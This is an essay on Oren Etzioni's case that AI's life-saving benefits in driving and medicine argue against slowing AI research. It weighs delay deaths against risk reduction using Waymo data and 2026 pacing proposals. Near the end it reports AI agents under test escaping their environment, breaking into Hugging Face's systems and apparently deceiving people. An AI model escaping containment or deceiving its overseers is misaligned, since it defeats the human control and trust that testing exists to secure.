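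Waymo's record makes their dilemma less pressing. If its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes also holds for deaths, its cars have already passed the 75 percent threshold on city streets, and even the stricter policy would allow them there.

In a 2026 essay, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin writes about the newer situation, in which driverless cars exist but many people do not want them. He argues that people demand flawless machines while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause, and that this double standard "allows people to die" by slowing adoption. He blames it partly on drivers' belief that they are better than average, which leads them to compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. He says that about 115 Americans would have died in ordinary crashes on the day of the San Francisco power cut, if it was an average day. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works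 out at about 100 a day.

Comparing driverless cars with the average driver is right for public health, but it is less decisive for any one person, because the human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Someone who is none of these has less to gain from a driverless car than the average driver does, and may be right to ask for better evidence.

Slotkin writes in his essay that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year. By the formula, preventing even 20,000 deaths at an 80 percent reduction would require driverless cars to do nearly two-thirds of all American driving. Even if public attitudes changed, that could not happen quickly, because companies would first have to build the cars and show that they work on freeways, on country roads and in snow.

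Slotkin and other clinicians, including Topol, make more specific demands in Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*. They name New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that have effectively blocked driverless cars or are trying to. They want governments to allow the cars where the data support it, and companies to report their mileage and submit to independent safety audits. The delay they object to comes from rules about using a finished product, whereas a slowdown in AI research might not keep any existing Waymos off the road.

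### The 2017 forecast

Etzioni forecast that many road deaths would be preventable within 10 to 20 years. Nine years later, his forecast looks accurate about the technology. He would have been uneasy in a car without a steering wheel in 2016. By 2026, driverless taxis were avoiding most of the serious crashes that human drivers would have had on the same streets.

The estimated national death toll for 2025 is only 2 percent below the 2017 figure, although deaths per mile fell by 6 percent. The decline continued into 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Officials have credited police enforcement, action against unqualified truck drivers and newer cars. Those explanations are incomplete, since deaths began falling in 2022, before the measures they describe. Driverless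 cars account for 0.006 percent of the driving, which is too little to explain the decline.

Driver aids may have done more for road safety than driverless cars. Automatic emergency braking, which is close to the kind of aid Etzioni preferred in 2016, prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. Rear-end crashes are seldom fatal, however, so the number of lives saved is hard to judge.

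Etzioni's 20-year period ends in 2037. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year from its 2026 level, its cars would account for 1 percent of American driving in about 2033 or 2034. They would not prevent the roughly 300 deaths a year in the example above until then.

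## Whether lives saved are a reason not to slow AI

In 2016 Etzioni used the prospect of fewer medical errors and car crashes to criticise people who made gloomy forecasts about AI. A year later, at Stevens, he used it to argue against two ways of slowing AI. One was a moratorium, a halt to AI work while society considers the consequences, which he admitted "can be quite appealing". The other was a tax on companies that use robots that take people's jobs, which Bill Gates had suggested (Delaney, *Bill Gates*, 2017).

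Etzioni first answered by pointing to international competition. China had said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world. The United States had an edge, and Etzioni was not sure it should give that up. He then turned to the cancer papers, the exhausted doctors and the texting teenagers.

These two answers are in tension. If the United States stops developing AI and China continues, Chinese researchers may still find the treatment or build the safer car, and Americans could buy it from them, perhaps later and on worse terms. The most lives would be lost if every country halted, but then no rival would pull ahead.

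Etzioni has since come to support the robot tax. When Gates proposed it again in August 2026, Etzioni told ABC News that taxing robots that replace workers made sense, according to *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026). He rejected Gates's other tax, on the tokens by which AI companies measure use and bill customers, as "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter". He also repeated his old worry, asking "if we slow down, do we get overtaken?" He doesn't mention patients or drivers in the interview as ABC reported it. But a driverless taxi replaces a worker, so the tax he now supports could fall on one of the technologies he expects to save lives.

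### Regulating products and leaving research alone

In January 2017 Etzioni was still against regulating AI. He told Xconomy that his favourite line had long been that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific Ocean needs climate change". By 1 September, when the New York Times published his article "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", he had decided that regulation was inevitable and that researchers should help shape it.

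Etzioni proposed regulating applications of AI but not research. He argued at Stevens that research moves too fast to regulate and that nobody can say exactly where AI stops and other computing begins, while applications such as cars and toys are easier to define. He wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, disclose that it is not human, protect privacy and avoid bias. He also wanted existing law to hold people responsible for their machines, so that the owner of a car that crashes could not use the AI as an excuse. He said NHTSA should check the safety of cars and that medical AI should also have to comply with rules.

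Etzioni's own rules would therefore apply to cars and medical tools, and delaying a safe car also leads to deaths. The delay can still be worthwhile, as hospitals' experience with the Epic sepsis program shows. But someone who accepts a delay to test a car cannot object in principle to a delay to test a more powerful model. Like his opponents, Etzioni has to weigh the deaths a delay would cause against the danger of releasing the model untested.

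### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni's 2016 article in MIT Technology Review. Much of their reply concerned his survey. Russell had taken part and chosen the answer "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among those who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

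They made two objections to Etzioni's complaint that pessimists overlook AI's benefits. The first was that it did not apply to Bostrom, his main target, who expects that people who succeed in controlling AI will make "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The second was that the complaint was nonsense, because engineers can study how a nuclear power station might melt down without denying the value of cheap electricity, and the prospect of cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying meltdowns.

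Etzioni's published response, dated 2 November 2016, did not address either objection. He apologised for quoting a colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that data were needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and he left time to settle their other differences.

The reactor analogy answers a complaint about discussing risk, but it does not settle whether to delay AI. Suppose the engineers find a flaw and ask to keep the reactor shut for a year, and a coal plant runs in its place. Coal smoke kills people, so the delay would lead to deaths even if the engineers are right to ask for it. Advocates of an AI moratorium have to weigh such deaths, but Dafoe and Russell did not, because they were asking for support for research on controlling AI.

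Horvitz, whose line about the absence of AI Etzioni liked to quote, had already combined the two concerns in a 2015 article with Thomas Dietterich, then president of the society whose fellows Etzioni later surveyed. Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* reports that they expected AI to save many thousands of people from road accidents and hospital errors. They also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risks seem "very small and far in the future". Like Dafoe and Russell, they wanted more research, which need not delay the use of AI in cars or medicine.

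### Which benefits a slowdown would delay

At Stevens, Etzioni described the AI of the day as "savants", each good at one thing. A moratorium on all AI in 2017 would have stopped work on the systems he was praising. The slowdowns being discussed in 2026 mostly target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and would affect some of his examples more than others.

Driving systems and programs that read mammograms or electrocardiograms are largely narrow AI. Hospitals and taxi companies could keep using them during a pause in frontier training, and their makers could keep improving them. A pause could still slow that progress, because makers of narrow systems borrow methods from frontier research, and a badly drafted law that rationed computer chips could delay both kinds of AI.

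A pause would affect general diagnosis more. The error-checking tool in the Nairobi clinics relied on a general-purpose model. A pause would not take that model away, but it would postpone a successor that might catch more mistakes. A pause might set back drug discovery the most. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, delay would do far more harm than anything Etzioni described. A later discovery would usually mean a later drug, though the loss would be smaller where trials, rather than ideas, are in short supply.

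Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI does not apply to Amodei, yet he calls in the same essay for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

### A short wait and a long halt

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described it as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown. Amodei wants a legal waiting period before companies can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has delayed the main training of its next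 model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's version restricts only research aimed at making future models more capable. The company could release a new model to hospitals on the first day, so any loss of life would come later, from slower progress on the models that follow.

Others go much further and call for a pause or a stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he says making the risk very small would take many years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called for a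 pause in frontier training, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the delay matters:

deaths from delay = lives AI would save a year × years of delay

fall in risk needed = deaths from delay ÷ population

Suppose, for illustration, that AI would save 10,000 American lives a year and that a 90-day delay in research means the benefits reach patients and drivers 90 days later. About 2,500 more people would then die. In a country of 340 million, the slowdown would offset those deaths if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by about 0.0007 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.9993 percent. A 30-year halt would lead to 300,000 more deaths and would need to lower the chance by about 0.09 points.

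The figure of 10,000 could be far too low. If AI prevented a million of the roughly three million American deaths each year, as Amodei's hopes for medicine might imply, every result would be a hundred times larger.

| Delay | If AI saves 10,000 lives a year | If AI saves 1 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2,500 deaths; risk must fall by 0.0007 points | 250,000 deaths; 0.07 points |
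| Six waits of 90 days | 15,000 deaths; 0.004 points | 1.5 million deaths; 0.4 points |
| 30 years | 300,000 deaths; 0.09 points | 30 million deaths; 8.8 points |

In the middle row, the waiting period applies to each new frontier model in turn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 90 days come to nearly a year and a half. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

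The calculation counts all deaths equally, although many victims of medical error had only months to live, while extinction would kill children too. It also leaves out people who have not been born yet. Correcting for either would make a slowdown easier to justify. Even so, the figure in the bottom right of the table should concern anyone who wants a halt lasting decades, because the risk can fall by 8.8 points only if it is at least that high to begin with.

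### What Etzioni can say in return

Etzioni can accept the arithmetic and deny that a slowdown would reduce the risk at all.

Etzioni might say that the danger is remote. His survey suggested that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and safety work done long in advance may be aimed at the wrong kind of machine. He also has an answer to arguments based on tiny percentages. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses a 2020 article in which he brought up Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. Nobody can measure a change of 0.0007 points, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution.

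This is a fair warning against trusting the exact figures in the table. It has less force if the risk is substantial, and many experts think it is. Dafoe and Russell pointed to Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. That is much higher than the tiny probabilities Pascalian arguments rely on, though "badly" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

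Etzioni's second possible answer is that waiting may not make AI safer. A ninety-day delay would help only if researchers used it to find problems and companies then acted on what they found. Lifland's view that safety needs years gives this answer some support. Few people would die because of a short delay, though it may achieve little, and a long delay could lead to very many deaths. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

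Etzioni's best answer is still the first one he gave at Stevens, which was about rivals. A country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one and end up in more danger. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026) likewise says that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a simple pause ever harder to imagine. Amodei himself opposes a pause, partly so that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead over China is short, but sees that as a reason to seek an international agreement. Enforcing such an agreement could be oppressive. On the panel with Hendrycks, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

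None of these answers depends on how many lives AI saves. But if any of them is right, a slowdown does not improve safety, and even a few avoidable deaths are a good reason to reject it.

### Self-driving cars and AI doctors as warning signs

Etzioni's 2020 article, "How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization", makes his position harder to defend. In it, he named developments that would show human-level AI was getting closer, and called them canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test. He believed that after one of these developments occurred, there would still be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must never do.

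The first two canaries are the technologies he expected to save lives. In 2017 he could present the benefits as near and the danger as distant, but by his 2020 test, the arrival of those benefits is evidence that the danger is approaching. As his forecast about cars and medicine comes true, his case for putting off precautions weakens. He can reply that the warning leaves enough time to take them. The forum post adds in his favour that engineers who get driverless cars and AI doctors into practical use will already have solved smaller versions of the safety problem.

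Waymo was running self-driving taxis by late 2026, but still mostly on mapped city streets. AI doctors were further off, because a human clinician still made the decisions in the clinical trials.

There has been at least as much progress on the other two signs. Language models now do well on Winograd schemas, the limited Turing test he had in mind, in which only common sense can settle what a pronoun refers to. At Stevens he stressed that people define a learning problem and label the examples, leaving the machine only "the last mile of learning". But AI now does part of the research that produces its successors, which is why Amodei wants a waiting period. By Etzioni's own test, then, it is time to start designing off switches.

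### The 2026 debate with Tegmark

When Etzioni and Max Tegmark talked on KUOW in 2017, they agreed that AI weapons could be devastating, especially in the hands of dictators. In their 2026 debate for the New York Post, both also said that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs, according to Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*.

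The two debaters disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame for an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Etzioni can still call AI a tool and ask for better security if people simply failed to secure the systems, but the comparison with anti-lock brakes looks much weaker if the agents' own behaviour was the main cause. Rob Reich, a political scientist on the Stanford panel, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception by the agents.

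Either way, the break-in happened during a test, before there was a product for Etzioni's 2017 rules to cover. Applying a legal limit on access to such tests would mean regulating research, which he had wanted to avoid.
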